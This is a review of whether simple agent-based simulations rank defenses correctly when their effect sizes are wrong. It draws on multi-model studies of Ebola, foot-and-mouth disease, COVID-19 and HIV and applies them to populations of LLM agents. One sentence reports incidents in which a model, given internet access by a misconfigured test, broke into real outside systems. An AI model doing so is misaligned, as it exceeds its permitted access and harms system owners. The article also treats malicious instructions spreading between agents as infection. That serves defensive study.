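# Rankings and Effect Sizes in Stylized Simulations of LLM Agent Populations

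## Stylized simulations, real model runs, rankings and effect sizes

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many individual agents follow rules and interact, producing group outcomes that nobody programmed directly. *Agent-Based Modelling* (Shoukat and Moghadas, 2020) lists the components as the agents, their environment, and rules for how they meet and what they then do. At each step, every agent perceives its surroundings, decides and acts. The economist Thomas Schelling published a famous example, the segregation model, in 1971. Agents of two groups occupy the cells of a grid, and an agent with too few neighbors of its own group moves to an empty cell. Even a modest preference for similar neighbors can sort the whole grid into separate blocks.

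The same method can represent a population of AI agents. An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that acts through messages or tools over several steps, for instance by reading a request, searching a database and sending an answer to another agent. When many such agents share work or trade with each other, problems can arise across the population, such as a false claim spreading from one agent to the rest. The direct way to test a remedy is a real model run, in which every agent is an actual LLM. A stylized simulation takes less computing because it is an agent-based model whose agents follow a few simple rules instead of running an LLM.

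An intervention is a deliberate change meant to improve the group outcome, and a defense is an intervention against harm. An intervention's effect size is the difference it makes to a stated outcome, compared with no intervention. A ranking orders several interventions by their effect sizes on the same outcome. A stylized simulation leaves out nearly everything about how a language model reads and decides, so its effect sizes will often be wrong. Its ranking may still be right, because an error that shrinks every effect by the same factor does not change their order. How far a stylized simulation can guide the choice of defenses depends on whether its ranking is right in practice.

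### Why replace LLM agents with simple rules

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, measured how much running time a language model adds to a simulation. They ran Schelling's model on a 20 by 20 grid, about 80 percent full, and then ran it again with one LLM agent among the roughly 320 and no other changes. The LLM agent read a sentence from each neighbor ("Sky is beautiful" from one group, "Fire is beautiful" from the other) and called a tool to count the neighbor as similar or different. Twenty simulations took about 2 seconds with rules only and 8,917 seconds, almost two and a half hours, with the LLM agent.

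The share of satisfied agents rose from about 0.65 to about 1.0 along the same path in both versions. This is weak evidence that rules can replace language models in general, because one agent in 320 can hardly change the average, and the team had already ruled out two smaller models that misjudged neighbors or got stuck.

Cost also limits how many runs are practical. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 studies that use LLM agents to imitate human groups, and calculated the cost of a simple case. A hundred agents with ten interactions each per step, over 100 steps, make 100,000 calls to the model. At June 2025 prices, that cost $5 a run on OpenAI's cheapest model. Trying ten values for each of two parameters, with ten repeats of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. On the stronger GPT-4.1, at $100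 a run, the same plan costs $100,000 (the article mistakenly gives half a million). Prices change quickly, but the same plan will still need the same number of calls, and that number rises steeply with scale. If every agent can meet every other, ten times as many agents means about a hundred times as many interactions.

Repeats matter because both kinds of agents behave partly at random. An effect size is the difference between the average outcomes with and without the intervention, and a single run gives a poor estimate of either average. Most of the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed relied on a single run. Testing five defenses and a baseline with 100 repeats each takes 600 runs.

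There is also a safety reason. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes four incidents in which a misconfigured test left internet access open and a model, working alone, broke into real outside systems.

Scripted agents do only what their rules provide for. The main experiments in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) tested taxes, audits and similar controls, and ran on an ordinary laptop. The scripted agents mostly treated those controls as charges and did not change their conduct, whereas a language model might have adapted. The paper also includes checks with LLM agents, but the budget for model calls kept the samples small. A compromise between the two methods is a surrogate, a small statistical model fitted to an LLM agent's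 decisions and used in its place.

### The basic epidemic model

Many simulations of spreading harm borrow from a model that Kermack and McKendrick developed in the 1920s. It sorts a population into susceptible, infected and recovered members. Among LLM agents, "infected" might mean that an agent has accepted a malicious instruction and passes it on, and "recovered" that it has dropped the instruction and will not accept it again. With *S* susceptible and *I* infected members in a population of *N*, the numbers change over time as follows:

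d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI*/*N*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI*/*N* − γ*I*

Here β is the transmission rate and γ is the recovery rate. The product *SI* appears because infection requires a susceptible member to meet an infected one, and the model assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Members who leave the infected group join the recovered group.

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of agents that one infected agent infects when nearly all others are uninfected. In this model R equals β/γ, because an infected agent infects others at rate β for an average time of 1/γ. The outbreak grows at first if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. The effect size of a defense therefore depends heavily on the starting value of R. A defense that cuts transmission by 40 percent lowers an R of 1.6 to 0.96, which stops the spread, but it lowers an R of 3 only to 1.8, so the outbreak continues.

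Shoukat and Moghadas rebuilt the model with 400 individual agents, each with up to eight random contacts per step. A susceptible agent with *k* infected contacts caught the infection with probability 1 − (1 − *b*)^*k*, where *b* is the chance of transmission per contact. Infections lasted three to six steps. Because *b* was unknown, the authors had to calibrate it. Calibration means setting a simulation's parameters from measurements of the system it represents, but for their illustration they simply assumed a target R of 1.6. They tried values of *b*, counted how many agents the first case infected, and settled on 0.047 after 500 runs. At that value, an agent with two infected contacts has about a 9 percent chance of infection in that step.

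They then ran the finished model 500 times. In many runs the first case recovered before infecting anyone, while others produced full outbreaks, so the average curve lay below many of the individual ones. Someone who ran the model only once could have concluded either that the disease was harmless or that it was dangerous, depending on the run.

The model's R of 1.6 is not evidence for the model, because the authors chose *b* to produce it. Evidence has to come from validation, which means testing a simulation on outcomes that were not used to set its parameters, such as the height or date of the outbreak's peak in this case. Likewise, a simulation tuned until it reproduces the measured order of five defenses has not predicted that order.

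### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Researchers who report that a simulation "agrees" with something may have compared it with another simulation, with LLM agents or with people.

Comparing models with each other shows whether a ranking depends on the modeler's choices. If several teams make different assumptions and all rank the same defense first, no single team's assumptions produced the result. But the teams may all share a mistake. Larooij and Törnberg point out that checking a new model against an old one assumes that somebody has validated the old one.

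The direct test of a stylized simulation of an AI population is whether its simple rules match the behavior of real LLM agents. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), a study of deception in a sustainability game, has the right design for this test because it covers the same range of settings with rule-based agents and with LLM agents, and uses the rules as a transparent reference for interpreting the LLMs. *SocioVerse2* (2026) does the reverse, taking classic rule-based models, with populations from 40 to 810, as the standard and testing whether LLM agents reproduce their behavior. Such a match is harder to interpret because language models are trained on the scientific literature and may be repeating a published pattern, a risk that Larooij and Törnberg call data leakage. Reproducing a pattern also does not establish that two populations would respond alike to an intervention.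 Even a good match in the ranking of defenses strictly holds only for the language models and prompts that the researchers used.

When researchers compare LLM agents with people, the agents become the simulation, and human behavior is the standard for judging it. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), for example, gave simulated users a feed of 40 posts at each of 20 steps, either unaltered or altered in one of four ways, and checked an intervention's simulated effect against a field experiment with people. Success in such a test supports using LLM agents to study people, but not using simple rules to study LLM agents. A company that wants to protect a network of LLM agents may not care whether they resemble people. The comparison is still informative because it also tests whether an inexpensive substitute preserves the effects of interventions.

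### Measuring agreement

The numbers in the table are invented. They show by how many percentage points each of five defenses reduces the share of agents harmed, first in a stylized simulation and then in real model runs.

| Defense | Reduction in simulation | Reduction in real model runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 18 |
| B | 30 | 15 |
| C | 22 | 6 |
| D | 10 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 1 |

Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). Five defenses form ten pairs. Nine pairs have the same order in the simulation and the real runs, and one pair, C and D, is reversed. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

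Top-choice regret is the benefit lost by picking the simulation's best intervention instead of the truly best one. Defense A leads both columns, so regret is 0. Picking a defense at random would lose 8.4 points on average. The measure comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers often have to use recorded data to choose among decision policies before trying any of them. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a general version, in which the user tries the top few candidates and keeps the best.

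Regret can change while tau stays the same, because tau gives a mistake at the top of the list the same weight as one at the bottom. Suppose the real runs had given A 15 points and B 18, and had put C ahead of D. There would again be one pair in the wrong order, so tau would still be 0.8, but the buyer of A would now lose 3 points.

Neither measure depends on the size of the simulated effects. Multiply the whole simulation column by ten and both stay the same. The calibration slope does register size: it is the slope of the line that predicts measured effect sizes from simulated ones, and 1 means the scale is right. (It shares a word with calibration in the earlier sense, but it measures a fit and adjusts nothing.) The usual least-squares line through the five invented points is

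measured reduction ≈ 0.4 + 0.43 × simulated reduction

so each additional point in the simulation is worth a little under half a point in reality. In medical statistics, where the measure is common, *Calibration*, a 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues, explains a slope below 1 as a sign that predictions are too extreme. One should read the slope together with the line's starting value, here 0.4. A simulation that overstated every defense by exactly 10 points would have a perfect slope of 1 and a starting value of −10.

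How much the slope matters depends on the decision. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which deals with health care, omits a standard measure of error size because estimates only need to correlate well with the truth when the aim is to choose among candidates. That is reasonable for a buyer who will install one of the five defenses whatever happens. Another buyer might need a reduction of at least 20 points before the system is safe enough to switch on. In the simulation, A, B and C all meet that threshold, but in the real runs none does, and the best falls 2 points short. Relying on the simulation, this buyer would have a nearly correct ranking and pick the right defense, with a regret of 0, but would switch on a system that should have stayed off. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the same distinction between choosing a policy, for which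 relative values are enough, and deploying it, which may require an absolute measure of the cost and danger.

### Agreement by chance

Short rankings can easily agree by chance. Three interventions have only six possible orders, so a random order would match the true one 1 time in 6. Five interventions have 120 possible orders. One matches the true order, and four others differ from it only by a swap of two neighbors, which gives a tau of 0.8. A random order thus has a tau of 0.8 or better in 5 of 120 cases, about 4 percent. It also puts the best defense first 1 time in 5, so a regret of 0 in one study of five defenses is modest evidence by itself.

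A chance match becomes more likely when researchers measure many outcomes and report the one that fits. With three interventions and ten unrelated outcomes, a random ranking would perfectly match the ranking on at least one outcome about 84 percent of the time. Real model runs are also expensive and usually few, so measurement error can change the ranking. In the invented example, C and D differ by only 2 points in the real runs. A second batch might well reverse them, raising tau from 0.8 to 1 without any change in the simulation.

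## Ebola: 37 models of one outbreak

By the end of March 2016, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had caused 28,646 cases and 11,323 deaths. In 2014, a simulation by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could report 550,000 cases by January 20, 2015, if nothing changed, according to the agency's *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*. Chowell (2017) found that most models overestimated the peak and final size of the epidemic, partly because they ignored how people react to an outbreak.

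*Essential information* (Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues, 2017) examined whether the published Ebola models ranked interventions alike even though they disagreed about size. This study, its 2019 follow-up and the work on foot-and-mouth disease described below all compare models with other models. None of them involves LLM agents.

### Putting the models on a common footing

Li and colleagues found 55 Ebola models and kept the 37 that were compartmental. A compartmental model counts the people at each stage of a disease, as Kermack and McKendrick's equations do. All 37 models had stages for susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious and removed people. Eight also had separate stages for hospital patients and for the dead awaiting burial, whose bodies can infect mourners. Five added only the hospital stage, seven added only the funeral stage and 17 added neither.

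The 37 models were not fully independent. They came from 18 publications, and many authors had fitted similar equations to data from several countries. Nine of the models described earlier outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda.

The team rewrote every model in the same program, with 10 infectious people in a population of 10,000, and ran each one 100 times for each intervention. Three interventions cut transmission by 30 percent, one in the community, one in hospitals and one at funerals. A fourth cut the share of patients who die by 30 percent, which means fewer infectious bodies, and the fifth raised the share of patients in hospital by 30 percent. These percentages are the interventions' effectiveness, or how much each one changes its immediate target. Effectiveness is an assumption of the simulation, and the effect size, here the number of cases avoided, is a result.

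### Agreement on the order but not the size

Without intervention, the projected caseload ranged from 184 to 9,887, with a mean of 5,615. This spread is unsurprising, since the published reproduction numbers ranged from 0.99 to 4.71.

The rankings varied much less. Reducing funeral transmission gave the lowest caseload in 22 of the 37 models, and reducing community transmission did so in 10. Reducing the death rate ranked first in three models, reducing hospital transmission in two, and increasing hospitalization in none. Reducing funeral transmission was among the top two in 29 models, and reducing community transmission in 33.

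Li and colleagues also calculated how much the caseload would fall if a decision-maker knew which model was right and could choose the best intervention for it, instead of the one with the lowest average caseload. This difference, called top-choice regret, averaged 11 percent of the caseload over the 37 models. Knowing only which stages the right model contained would save 9 percent, while knowing only whether it projected a small or a large epidemic, the subject of most of the public argument, would save 1 percent.

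The agreement on funerals is weaker than it looks because it comes almost entirely from models that did not represent funerals. All 17 models with neither a hospital nor a funeral stage ranked funeral measures first, as did four of the five with only a hospital stage. Only one of the 15 models with a funeral stage did so. Of the eight models with both stages, six ranked community transmission first.

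The cause is how the team added funerals to models that had none. It took average values from the eight most complete models and estimated that funerals accounted for 53 percent of transmission, the community for 38 percent and hospitals for 9 percent. In a model with neither a funeral nor a hospital stage, a 30 percent cut in funeral transmission lowered total transmission by 0.30 × 53, or about 16 percent. The same cut in community transmission lowered the total by about 11 percent, and in hospital transmission by about 3 percent. The 17 models all repeated this calculation, so the estimated shares fixed the order of the three cuts before anyone ran a simulation.

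That calculation is open to doubt, because in the eight full models a 1 percent cut in community transmission lowered R by 0.60 percent on average, while the same cut in funeral transmission lowered it by 0.24 percent. Part of the discrepancy may arise because the formula for the shares counts how many patients pass through each stage but not how long they stay there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their way of filling in missing stages may have made some comparisons unfair.

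Field data leave it unclear whether funerals or the community accounted for more transmission. If hospitals account for 9 percent of transmission, funerals must account for more than about 45 percent to outrank the community. In *Exposure Patterns Driving Ebola Transmission in West Africa*, Agua-Agum, Ariyarajah and colleagues (2016) analyzed records of 19,618 patients and found that funerals made up about 25 percent of reported exposures. But only a third of the patients reported any exposure, and an exposure does not necessarily cause an infection. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016*, a 2017 review, cites much higher funeral shares for particular months, with 60 percent of new infections in Guinea in August 2014 and 80 percent in Sierra Leone that November.

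Which intervention ranks first also depends on how one combines the models. Probert, Nicol and colleagues (2022), in *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models*, treated the 37 rankings as ballots. Funeral measures won under all four voting rules they tried, but community measures had the lowest average caseload, a difference the paper's abstract does not reflect. The two methods can disagree because a vote counts every model equally, while an average gives more weight to models in which the choice of intervention greatly changes the caseload.

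More hospitalization ranked below doing nothing in the ballots from eight models. In some of these, the effect may have been so small that the order was due to chance. But in a model of the 1976 outbreak in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, admitting more patients raised R because most transmission took place in hospitals.

### Equal effectiveness and achievable effectiveness

The main comparison in 2017 assumed that every intervention would change its target by 30 percent. In practice, burial teams might prevent most funeral infections while a hygiene campaign barely changes behavior at home, or the reverse.

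Li and colleagues therefore varied the effectiveness of one intervention at a time and held the other four at 30 percent. Community measures came first in 32 models when raised to 50 percent, up from 10. Funeral measures came first in only 4 models when lowered to 20 percent, down from 22. The shares given above explain much of this sensitivity. In a model without the extra stages, a 50 percent cut in community transmission lowers total transmission by 19 percent, while a 30 percent cut in funeral transmission lowers it by 16 percent.

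A follow-up, *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019), used the same 37 models and again simulated 10,000 people, but started with one infectious person and ran each case 1,000 times. It compared three groups of interventions: reducing community transmission, reducing funeral transmission, and improving hospital care by admitting more patients and preventing infections on the wards. It varied the interventions' effectiveness from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

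At equal effectiveness, community measures generally gave the lowest caseload, followed by funeral measures and then hospital measures. This is consistent with the 2017 result, in which funeral measures ranked first in 22 models, because the later comparison uses caseloads across all the models instead of counting first places. But if community measures are only 20 percent effective and funeral measures are 40 percent effective, funeral measures give the lower caseload.

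A ranking at equal effectiveness shows which route of transmission is most worth blocking, but choosing a program to carry out requires a ranking at achievable effectiveness. Similarly, a simulation of LLM agents in which every defense cuts transmission by 30 percent ranks the routes by which harm spreads. It is little help in deciding whether a particular message filter is better than a particular access limit, which requires measuring how much each defense achieves with real agents.

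How effective an intervention can be also depends on money. Li and colleagues drew three illustrative curves relating spending to effectiveness, which were not based on data from actual programs. Effectiveness rises quickly toward 100 percent on the first curve, rises slowly toward 100 percent on the second, and rises quickly but levels off at 75 percent on the third. The team assigned the curves to the three groups of interventions in all 27 possible combinations and ran each combination through all 37 models at three budgets.

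With the low budget, the ranking depended mostly on price. When one group of measures was cheap and the other two were expensive, the cheap group ranked first in all 37 models if it was community measures, in 36 if it was funeral measures and in 31 if it was hospital measures. With the high budget, the cost curves hardly affected the choice within a given model, and the choice depended mostly on which model was used.

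The next table shows average caseloads for a decision-maker who uses the same intervention throughout and for one who knows the right model and cost curves and chooses accordingly. The last column is top-choice regret.

| Budget | One choice for all cases | Best choice in each case | Regret in cases | Regret as a share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 1,829 | 1,486 | 343 | 18.7% |
| Medium | 881 | 515 | 366 | 41.5% |
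| High | 621 | 265 | 356 | 57.3% |

Regret measured in cases hardly changes as budgets grow. It rises as a percentage because larger budgets leave fewer cases to divide by. But Li and colleagues emphasize the percentages and conclude that better information is especially valuable when budgets are large.

Even when models broadly agree on a ranking, as they did in 2017, choosing the wrong intervention can lead to many more cases. With a high budget, choosing the intervention that was best overall left more than twice as many cases as choosing the best one for each model, and nearly all of that gap came from not knowing which model was correct. This is probably because a strong intervention can push R below 1 and stop the outbreak, but only if it blocks the most important transmission route.

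### Foot-and-mouth disease

A single model's parameters can also be uncertain, especially early in an outbreak. Probert, Jewell and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Real-time decision-making during emergency disease outbreaks*, using two epidemics of foot-and-mouth disease, a viral infection of livestock. One struck more than 2,000 farms in the United Kingdom in 2001, and the other 290 farms in Miyazaki, Japan, in 2010. Their simulation was closer to an agent-based model than the Ebola models were, because it represented every farm individually, including about 188,000 in the United Kingdom.

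For each week of each outbreak, the team fitted the model to the data available at the time and projected how many animals farmers would have to cull under six or seven control strategies. It then repeated the projections with parameters fitted to the whole outbreak.

After one week of the British outbreak, the average projections for the vaccination strategies were ten times too large by this standard. Yet vaccination within either 3 or 10 kilometers of infected farms ranked first from the beginning, and by week five the whole ranking matched the one based on complete data. In Miyazaki, two weeks of data were enough to identify the best three strategies. The comparison improved more with better knowledge of the locations of undetected infections than with better estimates of transmission. In the second week, for example, the British model wrongly placed some infections in the north of Scotland.

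That week's projections also show how early estimates can mislead. The minimum legal policy, culling only infected farms and their dangerous contacts, appeared almost as good as vaccination, and a government might reasonably have preferred it to avoid the cost and controversy of stronger measures. With parameters from the full outbreak, it performed far worse. Vaccination was at the top both times, so the ranking alone would not have revealed the problem. The early projection underestimated the gap between the two strategies, and a government needs to know the size of that gap to weigh benefits against costs.

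This study checked the model's ranking against one from the same model with more data, so any mistake built into the model affects both rankings. The choice of outcome also favored vaccination, because vaccinated cattle did not count as culled.

The ranking of control measures can reverse when they are judged by a different outcome. *Decision-making for foot-and-mouth disease control*, by Probert, Shea and colleagues, showed this for a hypothetical outbreak in northern England, and the 2022 voting study reanalyzed four of the paper's models. When the aim was to lose as few cattle as possible, culling all livestock within 3 kilometers of infected farms ranked first in 4 percent of the simulated comparisons and last in 56 percent. It ranked first in 56 percent when the aim was to end the outbreak quickly.

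*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023) reports that COVID-19 models also differed more about the size of an epidemic than about how interventions ranked.

### The missing true ranking

Nobody has checked the simulated Ebola rankings against measured effects, because the true ranking is unknown. Governments and aid organizations introduced many measures at once, and *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* concludes that the separate benefit of each remains unclear.

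The closest substitute is a comparison between districts by Agua-Agum and colleagues, who found that R was about 0.10 lower where the share of patients reporting a funeral exposure was 10 percentage points lower. They caution that this does not prove cause and effect, since other improvements may have come at the same time as safer funerals.

Agreement among the 37 models cannot fill this gap, because in all of them a funeral measure lowers transmission at funerals and leaves people's behavior otherwise unchanged. In Guinea, the authorities banned traditional burials, and many people feared that the dead and their relatives would be cursed. Families hid patients from treatment centers they distrusted, and in Sierra Leone secret burials helped keep the epidemic going into 2015. A ban that drives burials into hiding could achieve much less than 30 percent, or even make matters worse, and none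 of the 37 models would show this.

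## COVID-19: competing models of when to reopen workplaces

For *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Katriona Shea and colleagues asked independent teams to answer one question about COVID-19 with their own models during the pandemic. In the Ebola study, one team reran all 37 models, which came from published papers. The COVID-19 study also compares models with other models and involves no LLM agents.

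Sixteen groups contributed 17 models, including ten compartmental models, five agent-based models and a neural network. The groups modeled a generic US county of about 100,000 people that had closed its nonessential workplaces and had recorded 180 cases and six deaths by May 15, 2020. They projected the next six months under four strategies: staying closed, reopening when new daily cases fell below 5 percent of their peak, reopening two weeks after the peak, and reopening immediately. Schools stayed closed in all four. For each strategy, the groups reported total infections, total deaths, the peak number of hospital patients, the probability of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces were closed.

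The teams sent in their first projections in June. The organizers then showed everyone the results without names, so that nobody would defer to a famous group, and an independent facilitator led a discussion. The teams submitted revised projections in July.

The discussion uncovered misunderstandings that looked like scientific disagreement. Teams had counted closed days from different starting dates, so they reported different totals even for the strategy of never reopening, where the total is 184 days by definition. The second strategy had originally required cases to fall to 1 percent of the peak. In several models this never happened, so the strategy was identical to staying closed. The organizers therefore changed the threshold to 5 percent.

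Each team supplied a full probability distribution for every outcome instead of a single number. Shea and colleagues averaged these distributions, giving each team equal weight. If two models produce narrow distributions around different numbers, the average is a wide distribution that covers both, so the disagreement remains visible.

### Agreement on order, disagreement on size

The table shows the combined projections. The third column gives effect sizes, with immediate reopening as the baseline.

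| Strategy | Median infections | Reduction | Median days closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stay closed | 8,527 | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen at 5% of peak | about 16,400 | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after peak | about 26,000 | 46% | 96 |
| Reopen at once | 48,100 | – | 0 |

The combined projections put the strategies in this order for all four health outcomes. Individual models mostly gave the same order for each outcome, and all 17 ranked immediate reopening worst for total infections.

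The models differed far more about the size of the outcomes. With workplaces kept closed, the combined distribution had a median of 73 deaths and an interquartile range of 12 to 228. Individual models tended to capture less than half of this uncertainty, so a county that consulted only one team would have received a misleadingly precise estimate.

The order of the strategies varied more across models for the probability of a new outbreak, which the study defined as more than 10 new reported cases in a day. This threshold is low for a county of 100,000, and the combined projection gave a 71 percent chance of crossing it even with workplaces closed. If a model makes an outbreak almost certain under every strategy, the four probabilities are nearly equal and their order can be due to chance. Shea and colleagues list such near-ties as a cause of disagreement, along with genuine scientific differences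 and remaining misunderstandings. A simulation of LLM agents would have a similar problem if it measured only whether a malicious instruction ever reaches a tenth agent. Counting the agents that accept the instruction would distinguish the defenses better.

As with foot-and-mouth disease, measuring a different outcome can reverse the ranking. Judged by days closed, immediate reopening is best and staying closed is worst, the exact reverse of the health ranking (Kendall's tau = −1). The projections did not support the researchers' hope that the 5 percent rule would allow earlier reopening with little or no harm to health.

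Even a single outcome can support different conclusions. The median peak in hospital patients was similar whether workplaces stayed closed or reopened two weeks after the peak. But a county with 200 hospital beds had an 11 percent chance of running out if workplaces stayed closed and a 34 percent chance if they reopened. The cutoff date also matters, because infections after November 15 did not count. A county that stayed closed reached that date with roughly 40,000 more people who had never been infected, and whether it had prevented those infections or only postponed them depended on what happened next.

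### How much of the agreement was built in

As with the Ebola models, some of this agreement may come from shared assumptions. The four strategies differ in how long workplaces stay closed, and in almost any model where closures reduce contact, a longer closure means fewer infections by November. Shea and colleagues describe the consistent ranking as unexpected because nobody yet knew how well closures worked, but models can agree on this order even if they disagree about the size of the effect. Ranking closures against a different kind of measure, such as masks or testing, would have been a harder test because the order would have depended on the size of each effect.

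The researchers looked for assumptions that affected the ranking by comparing the results with a detailed checklist that every team completed about its model. They found no obvious link between any assumption and the rankings, and none that would have changed the best strategy. This search could only detect assumptions on which the models differed. If all 17 models shared a wrong assumption about how people respond to a long closure, the comparison would not have revealed it. Combining the projections does not help either. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a simulation study of methods for combining projections, acknowledges that its own tests assume that reality lies within the range of the models, and that this is unlikely in practice.

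A more direct approach is to deliberately vary the assumptions. In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) examined two leading models for estimating the effects of public health measures from data and built six variants with different structures. The published estimates were robust across the models that allowed for random variation in transmission. This is better evidence than agreement among models that happen to be similar, but it covers only the assumptions the team thought to vary.

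Including an obviously bad option also inflates agreement. Wade-Malone, Howerton and colleagues (2024) measured this in *When do we need multiple infectious disease models?* using 2,091 versions of the basic epidemic model, with reproduction numbers from 1.5 to 12.5. For each version, they ranked three options by total infections: doing nothing, cutting transmission by 30 percent, and vaccinating about 1 percent of susceptible people per day. They then calculated agreement across all the rankings using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings).

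W averaged 0.8 across randomly chosen sets of models. It fell to 0.19 when the team removed the option of doing nothing, which every model ranked last. Most of the drop is arithmetic, because W is already 0.75 if all the models rank the same one of three options last and split evenly over the other two.

Which intervention ranked first depended largely on R. In one version with an R of 5, vaccination left 919 of 1,000 people infected and the cut in transmission left 961. In another, with an R of about 2.9, vaccination left 847 infected and the cut in transmission left 797. The ranking often varied among models with an R between 3 and 4, but in that range the two interventions never differed by more than 44 infections per 1,000 people, compared with as many as 250 elsewhere. A wrong choice there would therefore cause little top-choice regret.

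The team found a similar pattern in real projections from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which regularly asked several modeling teams to project the same four scenarios. The team analyzed 728 sets of projections, each for one location in one of 14 rounds. In 70 percent of the sets, at least three-quarters of the models agreed on the rank of the first scenario, usually the most optimistic. The figure was also 70 percent for the last scenario, usually the most pessimistic, but 37 and 33 percent for the two in between. Some scenarios differed in the properties of new virus variants, so the comparisons were not all between interventions.

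The agreement was still more than chance would produce. In 77 percent of the sets, W was higher than in at least 90 percent of artificial sets that had the same range of projections for each scenario but no consistency within a model. But anyone choosing a defense for LLM agents will probably have discarded the useless candidates already, so the relevant figure is how well simulations agree on the serious ones.

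### Combining conflicting rankings by vote

If models disagree about the best intervention, averaging their projections can let one extreme projection determine the choice. Probert and colleagues illustrate this with four models that project outcomes of 0, 200, 10 and 20. The decision-maker takes one action if the outcome is below 25 and another if it is not. Three of the projections support the first action, but the average of all four is 57.5, which supports the second.

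Counting the models' rankings as votes, as they did for Ebola, avoids this. It also reduces the problem of teams that define an outcome differently, because each comparison stays within one model. The result can depend on the voting rule, as in this invented example with nine models and three interventions:

| Number of models | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
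| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 3 | Z | Y | X |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |

- First-past-the-post counts only first choices, so X wins with four votes.
- The alternative vote eliminates the intervention with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes until one intervention has a majority. Here Y drops out, its two votes go to Z, and Z beats X by 5 to 4.
- The Coombs method also looks for a majority, but it eliminates the intervention with the most last places. Here X drops out, its four votes go to Y, and Y beats Z by 6 to 3.
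- The Borda count gives three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third. Y wins with 20 points, while X and Z have 17 each.

Y would also beat either of the others in a direct contest, but it has the fewest first choices. Someone who picks the rule after seeing the rankings can therefore pick the winner, so the organizers of a comparison should set the rule beforehand.

Probert and colleagues tested how easily unreliable models could change the result. Adding models that ranked the interventions at random had a limited effect. In the foot-and-mouth study, which had four models, the original winning intervention still won more than 60 percent of the time after the team added ten times as many random models.

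Adding models that all favored the same intervention distorted the result more. When the aim was to end the outbreak quickly, adding one or two of them to the original four was enough to change the winner. The paper notes that this bias can arise when several models have a similar structure. Voting therefore does not correct for shared assumptions, because five near-copies of one model get five votes.

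### Matching an epidemic without matching the effect of an intervention

A comparison of HIV models suggests that trusting only models that have matched real data is not enough to solve the problem of shared assumptions if the data describe only what happened without the intervention.

In *Comparison of two simulators for individual based models in HIV epidemiology*, Hendrickx, Sousa and colleagues (2021) studied eight agent-based models of HIV among heterosexual adults in Yaoundé, Cameroon. They built four with each of two simulation programs, Simpact Cyan and StepSyn. They calibrated all eight to estimates of HIV prevalence from 1989 to 1998, then validated them against the prevalence in 2004.

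They then simulated a campaign, beginning in 1990, that reduced the average number of sexual partners by 6 percent. The table shows how much the campaign reduced the total number of HIV infections among women by 2005. In the third row, the Simpact Cyan model also includes the amount of virus in a person's blood, and the StepSyn model also includes the stages of genital herpes, which makes HIV easier to transmit.

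| Version of the model | Simpact Cyan | StepSyn |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic | 20% | 31% |
| With people entering and leaving the population | 13% | 40% |
| With more detailed transmission | 22% | 23% |
| With both additions | 12% | 32% |

For women, the two models with both additions came closest to the measured prevalence in 2004, with almost identical errors (0.011 and 0.012 on the study's scale). But one predicted that the campaign would reduce infections by 12 percent, and the other predicted 32 percent. Their close match to the epidemic without the campaign did not validate either prediction.

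Other data did not show which model was better. The StepSyn model was more accurate about prevalence in men, while the Simpact Cyan model was closer to the measured share of couples in which only one partner had HIV. A short trial might not have helped either, because the eight models' predictions were similar for the first five years after the campaign began and diverged later.

The two programs' results still differed after the researchers added detail. When they let people enter and leave the population, the campaign's effect shrank in Simpact Cyan and grew in StepSyn. They attribute the opposite changes to migration, which only StepSyn included.

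A gap this large could easily reverse a ranking of different kinds of interventions, though the study did not produce one. For example, another program that prevented 20 percent of infections in both of the best models would rank above the partner campaign in one model and below it in the other. Validating a ranking therefore requires measured effects of interventions that were not used in the calibration.

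### Checking COVID-19 projections against events

Shea and colleagues compared their projections with 84 US counties of about the same size that kept full or partial stay-at-home orders until November 15, 2020. The median county reported 48 deaths, compared with a projected median of 73. The middle half of the counties reported between 27 and 71 deaths, well within the projected range of 12 to 228. This is reasonable support for the projected number of deaths under closure, although many other outcomes would also have fallen within such a wide range. The comparison covers only one of the four strategies, so it cannot test how the models ranked them. As in Yaoundé, a model could accurately predict deaths in the closed counties and still be wrong about how many people would have died after reopening.

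A much larger evaluation by Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) has the same gap. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* checked the hub's 14 published rounds of projections against later cases, hospitalizations and deaths. A projection can fail because its scenario never happened or because the model was wrong. To separate the two, the team focused on the scenarios closest to actual vaccination rates and virus variants, and excluded the weeks after an unexpected variant had taken over. On average, such variants arrived 22 weeks into a projection.

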